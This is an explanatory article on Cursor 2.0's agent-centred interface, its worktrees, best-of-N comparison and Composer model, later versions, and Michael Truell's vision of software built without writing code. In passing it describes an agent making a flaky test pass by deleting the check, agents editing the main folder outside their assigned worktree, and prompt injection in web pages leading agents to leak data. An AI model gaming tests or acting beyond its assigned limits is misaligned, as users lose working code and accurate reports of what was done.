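# Cursor 2.0's multi-agent interface and Anysphere's vision of building software without writing code

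## What is Cursor, and what did version 2.0 change?

Cursor is a program for writing software with artificial intelligence. The American company Anysphere makes it, and it has been called Grok Build since 30 November 2026. It began as a text editor for programmers that could guess the next few lines of code. In version 2.0, released on 29 October 2025, Anysphere rearranged the program around coding agents, which are language models that carry out programming tasks by themselves. The user gives the agents instructions, checks their results, and can run several at once. Michael Truell, Anysphere's co-founder and its chief executive at the time of the release, has presented such changes as steps towards a way of building software in which people state what they want and machines write the code.

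### Editors, repositories and agents

Software consists largely of text files, thousands of them in a big project, which people write and change in a code editor. The editor colours the text to show its grammar, jumps from where a function is used to where it is defined, and marks errors as the programmer types. An editor that also includes tools for running and debugging code is an integrated development environment, or IDE. Anysphere built Cursor on Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's free editor, so anyone who knew that program would find Cursor familiar.

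A repository stores the project's files and their recorded history. Most programmers, and Cursor, use the version-control program Git to manage that history. When a programmer commits changes, Git stores a snapshot that anyone on the project can return to later. Git also allows branches, separate lines of history where one person can try something without disturbing the others. When the work on a branch is ready, its author opens a pull request, which submits the proposed changes for review before they are merged into the shared project. Reviewers read the "diff", a display of the lines added and removed, run the project's tests, and accept the proposal or send it back. If two people have changed the same lines in different ways, Git reports a conflict and someone has to decide which version to keep. Programmers worked this way long before language models could code, and agents' changes usually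 go through the same review.

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and checks the results in a loop until it marks the task as done. The model produces only text, and the software around it, called the "harness", turns some of that text into actions. If the model outputs a request to run the tests, the harness runs them and adds the results to the model's input for the next step. An agent repairing a broken login page might search for the relevant file, change two lines, run the tests, get an error, change a third line and run the tests again. The user can watch these steps or just see the finished diff.

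Cursor's first AI features left the programmer in charge of every line. Cursor Tab, the company's autocomplete model, proposes the next edit, and the programmer accepts it with a keystroke. Later versions added a panel beside the code where users could ask questions or give an agent a task and watch it change the files. By the time 2.0 came out, users could also send work to "background agents" on remote machines, and 2.0 renamed these cloud agents. Throughout these changes, the files stayed in the middle of the screen. In a statement, Cursor (2026) described its progress as going from completing a few lines of code to building "AI teammates".

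### Anysphere

Truell founded Anysphere in 2022 with Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger, whom he knew from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that the company's annual recurring revenue rose from $100 million to around $500 million between January and June 2025. In April 2026 Anysphere announced a partnership with the AI division of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, to train models, and on 14 August 2026 SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* that SpaceX paid in shares, at an implied value of $60 billion, and that Anysphere became a wholly owned subsidiary.

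The name change followed in November. According to Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, SpaceX kept the code editor and the choice of models from other companies, and Truell is now a senior vice president in its AI division. Ehsan also considered the product vulnerable, because developers had liked Cursor partly for favouring no particular model maker, and OpenAI reportedly planned to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, then extended it with no end date. Cursor needs rival companies' consent to let users run their models side by side.

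### The 2.0 interface

Cursor's team wrote in the announcement that the new layout was "centered around agents rather than files". An ordinary editor's sidebar lists the project's files, while the sidebar in 2.0 listed the user's agents and their plans. A plan is an outline of the steps towards a feature, which a model drafts before any coding starts. Users could have one model write the plan and another carry it out, in the foreground or the background, or have several agents draft plans at once and compare the results.

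In Cursor 2.0, a user could type one prompt and have up to eight agents work on it in parallel, a number that most news reports highlighted. Each agent worked in its own isolated copy of the code, which Cursor created with Git worktrees (extra working folders attached to the same repository) or on remote machines. The main use was to compare results from different models. Cursor's team reported that giving several models the same problem and picking the best result "significantly improves the final output", especially on harder tasks, but the announcement gave no figures. The Decoder reproduced a screenshot with three agents in the sidebar, running Composer, GPT-5 Codex and Sonnet 4, and the proposed changes to two files open for review on the right. SpaceX released a rewritten agent window for open testing in November 2026 and has said it can handle dozens or even hundreds of agents, according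 to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Agents that run commands on someone's own computer can also delete files by mistake, and a malicious instruction hidden in a web page may lead them to send private data elsewhere. Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, the list of changes in 2.0, describes a partial remedy on macOS, where sandboxed terminals are now on by default. Unless the user has put a command on a list of permitted ones, it runs in a closed-off environment where it can read and write the project's files but cannot reach the internet. This makes it less risky to leave an agent running without approving each command, but the agent can still damage the project's own files, and the user still relies on Git's history to restore them.

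Version 2.0 also included smaller changes in the same direction. Earlier versions let users manually attach context to a prompt, such as a web search or a list of recent changes. Anysphere removed many of these options, saying the agent could now gather that context itself. It also added dictation, so users could speak prompts instead of typing them.

### Reviewing and testing as the new bottlenecks

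Anysphere's staff use Cursor to develop Cursor. In the announcement, they wrote that as they used agents more, reviewing code and testing changes had become new bottlenecks. One would expect this, because when a model can produce in half a minute what used to take an afternoon, most of the remaining time goes into checking the result.

Cursor 2.0 added a single view of all the changes an agent had made. Agents often edit many files at once, and reviewers previously had to open them one by one. The view makes the changes easier to navigate, but it doesn't reduce the time a person needs to read and understand the code.

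Cursor 2.0 included a browser inside the editor for testing. An agent building a web page could open the page, try it out, find that a button did nothing, and go back to the code. The user could also click on an element of the page to send the agent its description from the document object model (the browser's structured record of the page), which is more precise than typing "the blue box on the left". The browser is useful for websites but of little use for software that has no page to look at, such as a payroll calculation or the control program of a pump. Even on a website, the agent is checking its own work against its own reading of the request.

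Anysphere claimed only that it was "starting to solve" both problems. Verification was still a complaint thirteen months later, when Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, described it as becoming the biggest bottleneck in AI-powered software development.

### Composer

Anysphere released Composer, its first in-house coding model for agents, alongside the new interface. Cursor's agents had previously run on other companies' models. Composer is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which means only part of the network is active for each piece of text. This reduces computation and makes the model faster.

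Anysphere specialised the model through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Cursor's *Composer*, each round began with a description of a software problem in a realistic codebase. The model could read and edit files, run terminal commands and search the whole codebase by meaning as well as by exact words, using the same tools it would later have inside Cursor. It could answer with a code edit, a plan or an explanation. Training required hundreds of thousands of simultaneous sandboxed environments, and Anysphere adapted the infrastructure for its background agents to supply them. Because speed was a goal, the training rewarded efficient tool use and doing things in parallel where possible. The team reported that the model also developed useful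 habits that no one had aimed for, such as writing and running unit tests, which are small automatic checks on single pieces of a program.

The headline claim was that Composer ran four times as fast as "similarly intelligent models" and completed most turns in under 30 seconds. The qualifier "similarly" is important because, as the team acknowledged in a footnote, the best models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, both outperformed Composer. In a conference talk published by AI Engineer, Lee Robinson of Cursor also placed Composer slightly below Sonnet 4.5, but above the best open models. These comparisons come from Cursor Bench, a private test that Anysphere made from real requests by its own engineers, with hand-picked solutions. The test usefully scores whether a change fits the conventions of the existing code, as well as whether it works. But outsiders could not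 rerun it, and it tested every model inside Cursor's own harness, which only Composer had been trained to use.

In *Composer*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) described trying the model on the day of its release with a favourite informal test, drawing a pelican on a bicycle, which confirmed only that it responded quickly. He also noted that Anysphere had not said whether it trained Composer from scratch or started from someone else's published model. Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cursor, avoided the question when users asked directly. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, also of Cursor, later said that the company had further trained an open-source base model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the base for Composer 2.5, a 2026 version, was Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

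Anysphere gave up some accuracy for speed because it had found with autocomplete that developers often want the smartest model that is still fast enough to keep them in the flow of work. Similarly, someone who waits 30 seconds for an agent still remembers exactly what they asked for and can correct a misunderstanding before the agent has built much on it. At a quarter of the speed, the same turn takes two minutes, and most people will have turned to something else. But fast turns also create a problem for a person supervising several agents. Four agents on separate tasks, each finishing in 30 seconds and getting a new instruction at once, would deliver a set of changes every seven or eight seconds on average. Nobody can review code at that pace, so a faster model makes the reviewing bottleneck worse unless the person lets some agents wait.

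The current model is Grok 4.7, which ran in most of the demonstrations on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, in November 2026. It follows Grok 4.5, and Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that Grok 4.5 was the first model SpaceX's AI division trained with Cursor.

### How users received the agent-first layout

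Some users did not want to supervise agents. One complained on Cursor's forum that the layout had changed without their consent. The user wrote that they were not "vibe coding" (building software by prompting a model without reading the code it produces) and wanted only "a code editor with crazy good autocomplete" and to ask the model an occasional question. The post received 17 likes. Another post, with 18 likes, asked why anyone would centre an editor on agents, since in the writer's experience they worked for hours without solving anything.

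Others liked the idea but had trouble using it. One user did not understand the setting for the number of agents until they learned from other threads that the agents all attempted the same task. Another found no way to have a further agent choose among the results, so they had to scroll through every attempt and merge by hand. They advised opening several ordinary chats instead. Commenters were warmer about Composer itself, including some who had liked Cheetah, the prototype Anysphere had tested before it. A forum thread in release week attracts annoyed and enthusiastic users, so it is poor evidence of how common either reaction was.

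According to the announcement, users who wanted their editor back could open files within the new layout or switch to the classic IDE.

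## How do several agents work on the same code at once?

If two agents worked in the same folder, they would overwrite each other's edits and run tests on each other's half-finished changes. On the user's own computer, Cursor 2.0 prevented this by giving each agent its own Git worktree. A worktree has its own files and branch but shares the repository's history, according to *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* in Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, a rival program.

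### One task in Cursor 2.0

Cursor's manual page *Worktrees* gives the example of asking three models, Sonnet, GPT and Composer, to fix a flaky logout test, meaning one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed the code. Suppose this test logs a user out and immediately checks that the session has ended, but the server occasionally needs a moment longer to end it.

In 2.0, the user selected the three models next to the prompt box and typed the request once. Cursor then created three worktrees in its own hidden folder, as a staff member explained in the forum thread *How do you get worktree edits to "apply"?*. A new worktree contains only the files that Git tracks, and programmers usually keep downloaded libraries and passwords out of Git, so users could write a setup script for Cursor to run in each new worktree. A typical script installs the libraries, copies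 the file of passwords and settings from the main folder, and updates the database structure. Without these steps, an agent could edit the logout code but might not be able to run the test.

Each agent then searched, edited and tested in its own worktree. In the talk *Replacing 12K LoC with a 200 LoC Skill*, Gomes (2026), the Cursor engineer who maintained the feature, said the program made it "physically impossible" for an agent to touch files outside its worktree. The barrier may have had gaps, since a user started a thread on Cursor's forum in January 2026 about parallel agents writing to the main repository. Worktrees separate only files. If all three copies of the settings file point to the same test database, one agent's test run can delete the account that another agent's test is about to log out, which makes the test look even flakier.

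Suppose the three agents try different repairs. One makes the test wait two seconds before checking. Another changes the logout function so that it finishes only when the server has ended the session. The third deletes the check. The test now passes in all three worktrees, but only the change to the logout function repairs the program. A pass is also weak evidence when the test is flaky. Without any repair, a test that fails one time in ten will pass a single run 90% of the time and 20 runs in a row 12% of the time.

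The user opened each agent's tab, read the changes, and pressed "Apply All" on the version they preferred to bring it into the branch open in the main folder. Cursor later deleted old worktrees to free disk space.

### The same task or different tasks

The setting for the number of agents confused early users because many expected the agents to divide the work. In the forum thread *What’s the point of multiple agents?*, a user who had tried three models on a large plan reported that Sonnet did best, which they already knew, and asked whether they should be coordinating the agents. A staff member replied that there was nothing to coordinate because this was best-of-N, in which the agents make separate attempts at the same task and the user keeps the best one.

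A user can give several agents the same task, hoping for a better result, and keep only one attempt. Giving them different tasks may save time, but the user keeps all the work, so someone has to make the results fit together. For example, an agent repairing the logout test and an agent redesigning the login page may both change the code that handles sessions. Worktrees let both agents finish, but their changes can still conflict when the user merges the branches.

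Users could already give agents different tasks by starting them one at a time. One person in the thread, who had more than 150 independent files to update, wrote the instructions once as a reusable command. They started one agent after another and reviewed the first agent's file while the later ones worked. As a workaround, others used a setup script to number the agents so they could assign each one a different task in a single prompt. The staff member conceded that comparing models had a narrow use and that splitting up tasks would probably help more people.

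Another user in the thread objected that running several agents meant reviewing several attempts after every message. They preferred to improve the prompt, because they thought most bad results came from unclear instructions, which every agent would receive. They did find parallel agents useful for hunting bugs, where three models followed different paths through the code and the user could use all the models' findings.

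### What best-of-N can gain

If each of N attempts succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With the made-up values p = 0.4 and N = 3, that probability is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784.

The user still has to pick out a correct attempt. If a judge, human or machine, does this 80% of the time when there is one, the user ends up with a correct repair about 63% of the time (0.784 × 0.8), at three times the cost of one attempt. Choosing at random would yield a correct repair only 40% of the time, the same as a single attempt, so the entire gain depends on the judging. With eight agents, the most that Cursor 2.0 allowed, at least one would succeed 98% of the time, but the same judge would pick a correct repair only 79% of the time.

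Real attempts are not independent, because the agents receive the same prompt, read the same misleading error message, and were trained on much of the same public code. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and each attempt succeeds 70% of the time, while half are hard, and each attempt succeeds 10% of the time. The average is still 40%, but at least one of three attempts now succeeds only 62% of the time, because the extra attempts mostly go to tasks that one agent would have solved or that none will. The 80% judge lowers this to 50%. If the attempts always succeeded or failed together, the extra two would add nothing.

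Different models should make less similar errors, though when Gomes demonstrated the feature with five models, his example of a verdict users could expect was that two models had done "basically the same thing". In *Cursor 2.0.x*, a user asked why anyone would run the same model twice, and a staff member replied that its approaches can still differ a lot on hard or visual tasks.

Mixing models also brings in weaker ones. If three models succeed independently 60%, 40% and 20% of the time, at least one succeeds 81% of the time, and the 80% judge lowers that to 65%. The best model alone would succeed 60% of the time for about a third of the cost. Several forum users advised using one good model consistently, and figures like these would support that advice. Best-of-N is more worthwhile when no model is clearly the best for the task and a good attempt is easy to recognise, as with the look of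 a web page.

### The automatic judge

Cursor 2.2, released in December 2025, added a model to judge the agents' solutions. After all the agents had finished, it gave one a thumbs-up and explained why in a comment. A staff member wrote in the announcement thread that the judge examined the logic of each solution and explored the codebase to confirm that it was correct. Cursor did not design it to favour short code, a particular style or a cheaper model. Such a judge might well detect that deleting the check in the logout test fixes nothing. But it could miss the same errors as the agents, and Cursor published no figure for how often it chose correctly.

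Waiting for every agent also meant waiting for the slowest model. Some users wanted the judge to combine the solutions, since one attempt could have the better design and another the better error handling. One user already did this manually by having two or three models write their answers to separate files, then asking a strong model to extract the best parts. They thought this worked better than picking one solution.

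### What went wrong

All the agents started from the same version of the code. Once the user applied one agent's result, the main folder no longer matched that version, and a second result might change the same lines. Cursor then showed the message "Another agent's changes have been applied", and a user in *Clarification on “Apply All” behavior across multiple agents* asked which agent's changes to choose. Other users saw only "Failed to apply to current branch". In version 2.0.34, "Apply All" sometimes could not find the files an agent had created, and staff in *Cursor multi-agent worktree unable to copy* recommended copying them by hand until the bug was fixed.

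People who used worktrees for different tasks also had a problem. If they applied an agent's work, undid it to make room for something else, and later came back with a small request, Cursor applied only the files from that latest request. A user in *Worktree (Parallel Agents) Workflow* found this fixed in version 2.4.31.

Comparing the results was hard even when the buttons worked. Commenting on the announcement of the judge, one user wrote that the agents sometimes produced "wildly different file names and structures", which made a line-by-line comparison impossible. Another wanted to run each version and click through it, which would have been easier than reading three sets of code. Users also ran out of disk space, because every worktree holds its own copy of the files and usually its own libraries. Gomes said some people created hundreds of worktrees.

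### Cursor 3 and the written instructions

Anysphere released Cursor 3 on 2 April 2026, according to Doolpa's *Cursor 3.2 Released* (2026). Its new Agents Window is separate from the editor and covers all the user's repositories. The sidebar lists agents on the user's computer, in worktrees, in the cloud and on other remote machines, including those the user started from a phone or Slack. Users can move an agent to the cloud before closing a laptop and bring it back to test its work. The company made this window the main place for running agents. It removed cloud agents from the editor and deprecated the editor's old menus for worktrees and best-of-N, according to Cursor's *3.0 · Changelog*.

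Two typed commands, /worktree and /best-of-n, replaced the menus. Gomes estimated that he had replaced around 15,000 lines of code with about 200 lines of written instructions. The best-of-N part went from perhaps 4,000 lines of code to 40 lines of text. The instructions rely on subagents, which Cursor had introduced in version 2.4. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task, and it has its own conversation.

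For the logout test, the user now types /best-of-n, the names of the three models and the request. The main agent reads the instructions and starts one subagent per model. Each subagent creates a worktree, runs the setup script and works there. The main agent waits for all of them to finish, criticises or grades the results, and helps the user choose, preferably with a table. The user can then ask the main agent to bring the chosen changes into the main folder and delete the worktrees.

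Gomes wanted less code to maintain for a feature that only advanced users needed. The change also let users begin an ordinary conversation and move the work into a worktree halfway through. The old feature did not work with several repositories, but an agent following the instructions could create a worktree in each and open one pull request for the website and another for the server behind it. Users could also ask the main agent to combine parts of different models' solutions, which some had requested since the judge appeared.

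In exchange, Cursor stopped enforcing the boundary around each worktree. It instead instructs the model to stay in its folder, an approach Gomes called "a bit vibes-based". Over a long session, a model can stop following that instruction and start editing the main folder. His early tests checked separately whether the model had worked in its worktree and whether it had changed anything in the main folder, since a model can do both. Haiku, a small Anthropic model, strayed very often, while Composer and Grok did much better, though Gomes gave no numbers and had not yet managed to simulate very long sessions. Anysphere had not trained Composer 2 on any tasks of this kind but was adding some for later versions.

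Users' complaints matched his account. Under the announcement by Cursor (2026), one wrote that they had tried more than 20 times without getting any session to use a worktree, and had gone back to Cursor 2. Another found that the agent had skipped their setup script, so it lacked the files it needed to run the project. The agent also used tokens (the units of text that companies charge for) to create folders and copy files, which the old program had done with a button. Staff confirmed that neither command worked in the mode for drafting plans. These were heavy users of the old feature, so the thread cannot show how many people the change hurt, but several described the same failures in detail.

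One user liked the commands and objected only to how Cursor had built them. They suggested a fixed tool that creates the worktree, runs the setup and switches the agent to the new folder. The model would decide when to call the tool, and ordinary code would carry out those steps. This would have kept most of the flexibility, because a model's judgement is useful for comparing three repairs, but using it to create a folder only adds risk.

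### How far built-in worktrees have returned

Gomes said in the same talk that Cursor would take "a small step back" and build proper worktree support into the Agents Window. Cursor released it in version 3.2 on 24 April 2026, three weeks after Cursor 3. Users could again choose a worktree in the interface and, according to Cursor's *Worktrees in Agents Window*, move a branch into the main folder for testing with one click. The first person to reply to the post asked when the feature would return to the editor.

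It had not done so by the latest version of Cursor's manual, which describes worktrees as built into the Agents Window only. In the editor, users still have to type commands for both worktrees and best-of-N. Cursor writes that changes in a worktree "stay isolated" from the main folder, but does not explain whether the program again blocks agents from writing elsewhere. Releasebot's *Cursor Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, lists no further change to worktrees from late September to early November. 凤凰网 reported that SpaceX's rewritten window no longer depends on the internals of Visual Studio Code.

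From version 3.5, Cursor cleans up worktrees more strictly. It checks every six hours by default and keeps only the newest 25 on a machine, across all projects. It may also delete worktrees in its folder that the user made by hand with Git, so it is safer to commit unfinished work there or raise the limit.

Cursor later added ways to split up work, which early users had wanted more than best-of-N. Version 3.2 added a command, /multitask, that breaks a large request into pieces for several subagents. Cursor's *Development environments for cloud agents* describes a later button, "Build in Parallel", that finds the independent parts of a plan and runs them at the same time, but keeps dependent steps in order. Cloud agents avoid some of the limits of worktrees because each has its own virtual machine and does not fill the user's disk.

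### Projects

With all these features, the user still started the agents and kept track of them. On 10 September 2026, Anysphere released a test version of Projects, in which a coordinator does this. *Introducing Projects*, by Robbins and Lindh, describes the coordinator as an agent that writes no code, which leaves it free to answer the user while other agents work. The user tells it what they want, and it plans the work, assigns the parts to other agents and brings the finished work back for checking. The company says one coordinator can direct thousands of agents over months.

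A project runs on its own computer in the cloud, so it continues when the user's laptop is closed. If something needs testing on the user's machine, the coordinator starts an agent there. Each project also has shared files, which Cursor syncs across every machine the project's agents use. Agents store their research in these files, along with what they have learned about the code and the user's preferences. An agent that worked out how to reset the test database before the logout test could write down the steps so that later agents would not have to rediscover them. A wrong note would also reach later agents, so the files need checking as much as the code does.

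The coordinator can also start work without a new prompt. Users can set it to run on a schedule, to follow their pull requests and repair failing tests, or to watch a Slack channel. If the channel is for bug reports, it assigns an agent whenever a report comes in, so a colleague's message that the logout test had failed again would be enough to start a repair.

Robbins and Lindh describe an engineer at Cursor who uses a project to keep the company's buttons, menus and other interface parts consistent. At first the engineer reviewed every change and corrected the wrong ones. Now the coordinator scans each new pull request, and when it finds the same mistake twice, it adds an automatic check for it. Robbins and Lindh expected the project to touch between 20 and 100 pull requests a day, with the engineer looking only at those that seemed to need attention.

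## What do Truell and his colleagues think will replace writing code?

A coordinator that assigns agents by itself differs from what Cursor's founders said they wanted in 2024. Since then, Truell has kept saying that people should describe software and leave the code to machines, but he has changed what he says about how people would describe it and how closely they would watch the machines.

### Speed and control

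The four founders discussed their expectations on the Lex Fridman Podcast in October 2024 (*Transcript for Cursor Team*). Truell hoped the programmer would stay "in the driver's seat" for a long time, able to change anything and to try things quickly. He contrasted this with the popular idea that people would build software by messaging a computer as if it were an engineering department on Slack. He disliked the delays this would involve, but he objected more to the loss of control. The engineering he enjoyed consisted of many tiny decisions about what exactly to build, although people outside the field may imagine that engineers just carry out a complete specification. Someone who types a request into a text box leaves those decisions to a bot. He made an exception for well-specified bugs.

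The founders wanted the machine to carry out what the programmer had already decided. Asif described the aim of Cursor's autocomplete as removing "zero entropy" edits, the keystrokes that add no information because earlier ones already determine them. Lunnemark wanted the AI to handle larger changes too. He and a colleague had spent about five days changing how data passed through Cursor's own code. He wanted to do that work in ten minutes by showing the AI a couple of examples, letting it apply the pattern everywhere, and answering its questions about any case that didn't fit.

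Truell also mentioned an idea he called weird. A programmer might read part of a codebase as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program's steps) and edit the outline while the machine changed the underlying code. He said the idea was still fuzzy and might not work, but in 2025 he made it the centre of his vision.

### A readable description of the program's logic

In May 2025 Truell said that Cursor's goal was "to invent a new type of programming", according to the *Michael Truell* transcript from Lenny's Podcast. He disagreed with people who thought programmers would keep editing code in languages such as TypeScript and Rust, because he expected the models to become far too good for that. He also disagreed with those who expected everyone to use a chatbot, because he thought a message like "change this about my app" was too imprecise to give a person full control. He thought the future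 would look "weirder than both", with people reading, pointing at and editing a written representation of their software's logic that was much shorter than the code.

On that podcast, he said the representation would look more like English. In a First Block interview, he said it would look "less like English" and more like a formal programming language that had evolved to a higher level, according to automatic captions quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from Michael Truell*. The two statements are compatible if he was comparing it with today's code in the first and with a chat message in the second.

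A formal language has fixed rules for which statements are valid and what each one means. Programming languages have moved to higher levels before. A Python programmer can tell the computer to sort a list without specifying where in memory each item goes, and a program translates that into the many small instructions the processor needs. Truell's representation would be another such step, and a few lines of it might stand for hundreds of lines of Python.

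Truell told Newton (2025), in *Why tech is racing to adopt AI coding*, that people should have to specify only "the minimal intent necessary", and the computer should fill in the rest. They might then build professional software without really looking at the code. He didn't think they could do so yet. In the First Block interview, he said anyone sharing a codebase with dozens or thousands of other people still had to read the code.

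Truell expected engineers to become "logic designers". He said on Lenny's Podcast that designers have good tools for drawing what a program will look like, but code is still the best way to specify how it works. With a better representation, engineers would spend more time on what the software should do and less on how the computer does it. He thought they could eventually be less careful too, but not for a long time.

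He also expected taste to matter more, by which he meant having the right idea of what to build. WordSpike's *Cursor CEO* (2025), a summary of his interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, quotes him calling taste "irreplaceable". Yet in the same interview he described using reinforcement learning to improve models' sense of visual design, so at least part of taste seems trainable. His argument is stronger for the choice of what to build, because somebody has to want the software. Willison (2026), speaking from outside the company in *Lenny’s Podcast*, similarly thought that typing out code is fading as a skill but that engineers still have to judge what is worth building, which trade-offs to accept and whether the result is secure.

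### Example: resetting a password

Suppose someone asks for a website to "let users reset their password". The site will probably email a link to a page where the user can choose a new one. The request doesn't specify how long the link should work, and if it never expires, anyone who later gets into the mailbox could take over the account. It also doesn't specify whether a new password should end existing sessions, which would log out a thief who had already broken in, or what to show when someone enters an address that has no account. "No such user" helps a person who has mistyped, but it also lets a stranger find out who uses the site.

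A structured specification could settle these questions in a few lines. This one is invented for illustration and does not follow any format of Cursor's:

```
when someone requests a reset for an address:
    if the address has an account, email a link valid for 30 minutes
    always show "If this address has an account, we have sent a link"
when the user sets a new password:
    end all of that user's existing sessions
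```

| Open question | With a prompt | With the specification | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the link expire? | The agent picks a time | The author chooses 30 minutes | The programmer sets a time or accepts a library's default |
| What happens to existing sessions? | The agent decides | The author ends them | The programmer ends them, or they stay open because no line closes them |
| What does the site show for an unknown address? | The agent words the reply | The author requires the same reply for every address | The programmer writes the reply or uses a library's |

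The agent may choose well, especially if it finds similar code elsewhere in the project. But the person who wrote the prompt won't learn what it chose by requesting a link, clicking it and logging in, because that works whatever the agent chose. To find out, they have to ask the agent, test the unusual cases or read the code.

The specification states the three decisions explicitly, so the author can see and change them. It still leaves others open, such as whether a second request should cancel the first link. Code determines what happens in every case, but the programmer may not have chosen that behavior. For example, if the programmer never thought about existing sessions, the program keeps them open.

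Some decisions may be too important to leave unspecified. In *Building your own software factory* (2026), Cursor engineer Eric Zakariasson says people should keep making the decisions in areas such as authentication, security, payments and databases.

### Is ordinary language too ambiguous?

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the classic case against programming in ordinary language in the late 1970s, in a note called "On the foolishness of 'natural language programming'". Some people hoped that programming would become easier if machines accepted instructions in English or Dutch. Dijkstra thought formal notation helped, because a few simple rules exclude all sorts of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language. He pointed out that mathematics had stagnated when mathematicians argued only in words. He also argued that giving the machine more of the work would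 not necessarily leave less for the person, because the two would have to communicate more, which could increase the work on both sides.

Truell accepts much of this. In the Y Combinator interview, he said that a text box would be an imprecise way to request changes even if the AI behind it could code as well as a human. He proposes a representation that keeps the formality Dijkstra valued but is higher-level than code.

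The difficulty comes from the gaps that the computer is supposed to fill. A language could fill them with fixed rules, such as making every reset link expire after 30 minutes unless the author says otherwise. The description would then always mean the same thing, and Dijkstra would have little to object to. But if a model fills the gaps, the same description could produce a link that lasts 30 minutes today and a week tomorrow. Asking people to write the minimum makes this problem worse because it leaves more gaps. Truell's position therefore answers Dijkstra's objection only for the decisions that people write down.

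Wilson Lin of Cursor describes the same difficulty in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, which compares a large group of agents to a compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions. A compiler preserves meaning at every step, whereas the agents' translation is "probabilistic at every one". Lin's team tried to narrow that difference with better coordination and repeated reviews. In its main experiment, agents built a database from an 835-page manual. Lin concluded that the specification becomes the unit of work and that the right description of intent becomes scarce.

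The manual described SQLite, a finished product, in great detail. A team building something new has no such manual, and to write one it would have to make most of the product's decisions in advance. A vague specification also causes more problems when many agents work from it. In *The Factory Model*, a commentary on Truell's ideas, Osmani (2026) warns that each agent will fill the gaps with its own assumptions and go wrong in a slightly different way.

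People do build software from ambiguous requests. Programmers ask their clients what they meant, and clients complain when they see the wrong thing. Samantha, a Cursor employee interviewed in Latent Space's *Cursor's Third Era*, works with agents in a similar way. She found that her requests often said too little, so she goes back and forth with the agent over a detailed plan before it starts. When it finishes, it sends her a video of the result, and she can see at once if it built a checkbox where she wanted a toggle. This works well for things that show on a screen, but a video of someone resetting a password wouldn't reveal that the reset link still works a month later.

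Zakariasson gives an example of an invisible choice. When models design a database, they tend to include foreign keys, which make the database check that a record exists when another refers to it. Cursor leaves foreign keys out of certain database changes to make those changes faster. The team wrote this down as a rule, and the company's automatic reviewer now flags any pull request that breaks it. Zakariasson recommends adding such rules when an agent does something unwanted. Each rule reduces the ambiguity, but someone has to notice the first mistake, which is easier with a slow database than with a security hole.

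### The warning about vibe coding

Truell rejected the comparison between vibe coding and his hope that people could stop looking at the code. At a conference in December 2025, he likened vibe coding to putting up four walls and a roof without knowing about the wiring or what lies under the floorboards (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’*). The method may be fine for a quick mock-up of a game or website, but he warned that if people keep adding floors, "things start to kind of crumble".

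Truell had explained on Lenny's Podcast that a vibe-coded project can grow so large that its creator can no longer change it, because the AI made many of the decisions and the creator doesn't know what they were. He wanted the readable representation to give people control over the details even when they didn't understand the code. Until it exists, someone who stops reading code can judge a program only by its behaviour and the agent's reports about it.

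### The third era

Truell's February 2026 essay, "The Third Era of AI Software Development", divides AI coding into three stages. In the first, as the blog cozypet summarises it, autocomplete predicts the next line as the programmer types. In the second, the programmer describes a task and watches an agent carry it out. In the third, which Truell said was arriving, developers define a problem, start a fleet of autonomous agents and review the finished work. He forecast that such agents would do most development work within a year.

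Truell called the result a software "factory". The developer's job was to build it by giving agents the tools, tests and instructions they needed to work alone. For the password reset, a developer might set up a test mailbox and a standing rule about sessions, so that any agent could build and check the feature without asking.

The forecast was much bolder than his earlier ones. In mid-2025 he told the technology analyst Ben Thompson that within six months to a year, engineers might hand off 20 or 25% of their job to be done from start to finish. In August he told Newton that AI could do over half of programming in a year or so, but only in the "bull case", if things went very well. He reminded Newton that people in 2017 had expected self-driving cars within a year. Six months later he expected agents to do most development work. The forecasts refer variously to an engineer's job, programming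 and development work, so they show that he grew more confident but not precisely how much his estimate changed. If "development work" means writing code, the last forecast could come true while engineers still spent their whole day deciding what to build and checking it.

He had some reason to be more confident. In August 2025 he told Newton that agents still needed to learn how to click through the software they had built, stay coherent over tasks that would take a person weeks, and learn from their mistakes. By early 2026 Cursor's cloud agents could test a program with a mouse and keyboard and return a video. Jonas, another Cursor employee, told Latent Space that the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were noticeably better at working out details on their own. Agents still didn't learn from experience as a colleague would, and Zakariasson described making up for this by saving corrections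 as written rules.

Truell's colleagues differed over how far the change had gone. Lee Robinson said "The IDE is kind of dead" at a sponsored event in January 2026, according to Every's *What the Team Behind Cursor Knows About the Future of Code* (2026). Zakariasson, an engineer at the company, gave a more modest account that spring, shortly after the essay appeared, saying that only parts of Cursor's product and organisation ran fairly autonomously. He used a scale from zero, where a tool completes lines of code, to five, where people supply goals and agents build, test and ship the software. He put most users of coding agents at about two or three, where they work back and forth with an agent or review most of what it writes. His own work was mostly at four, where he looked at the results first and then decided how much code to read.

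### Did the goal change?

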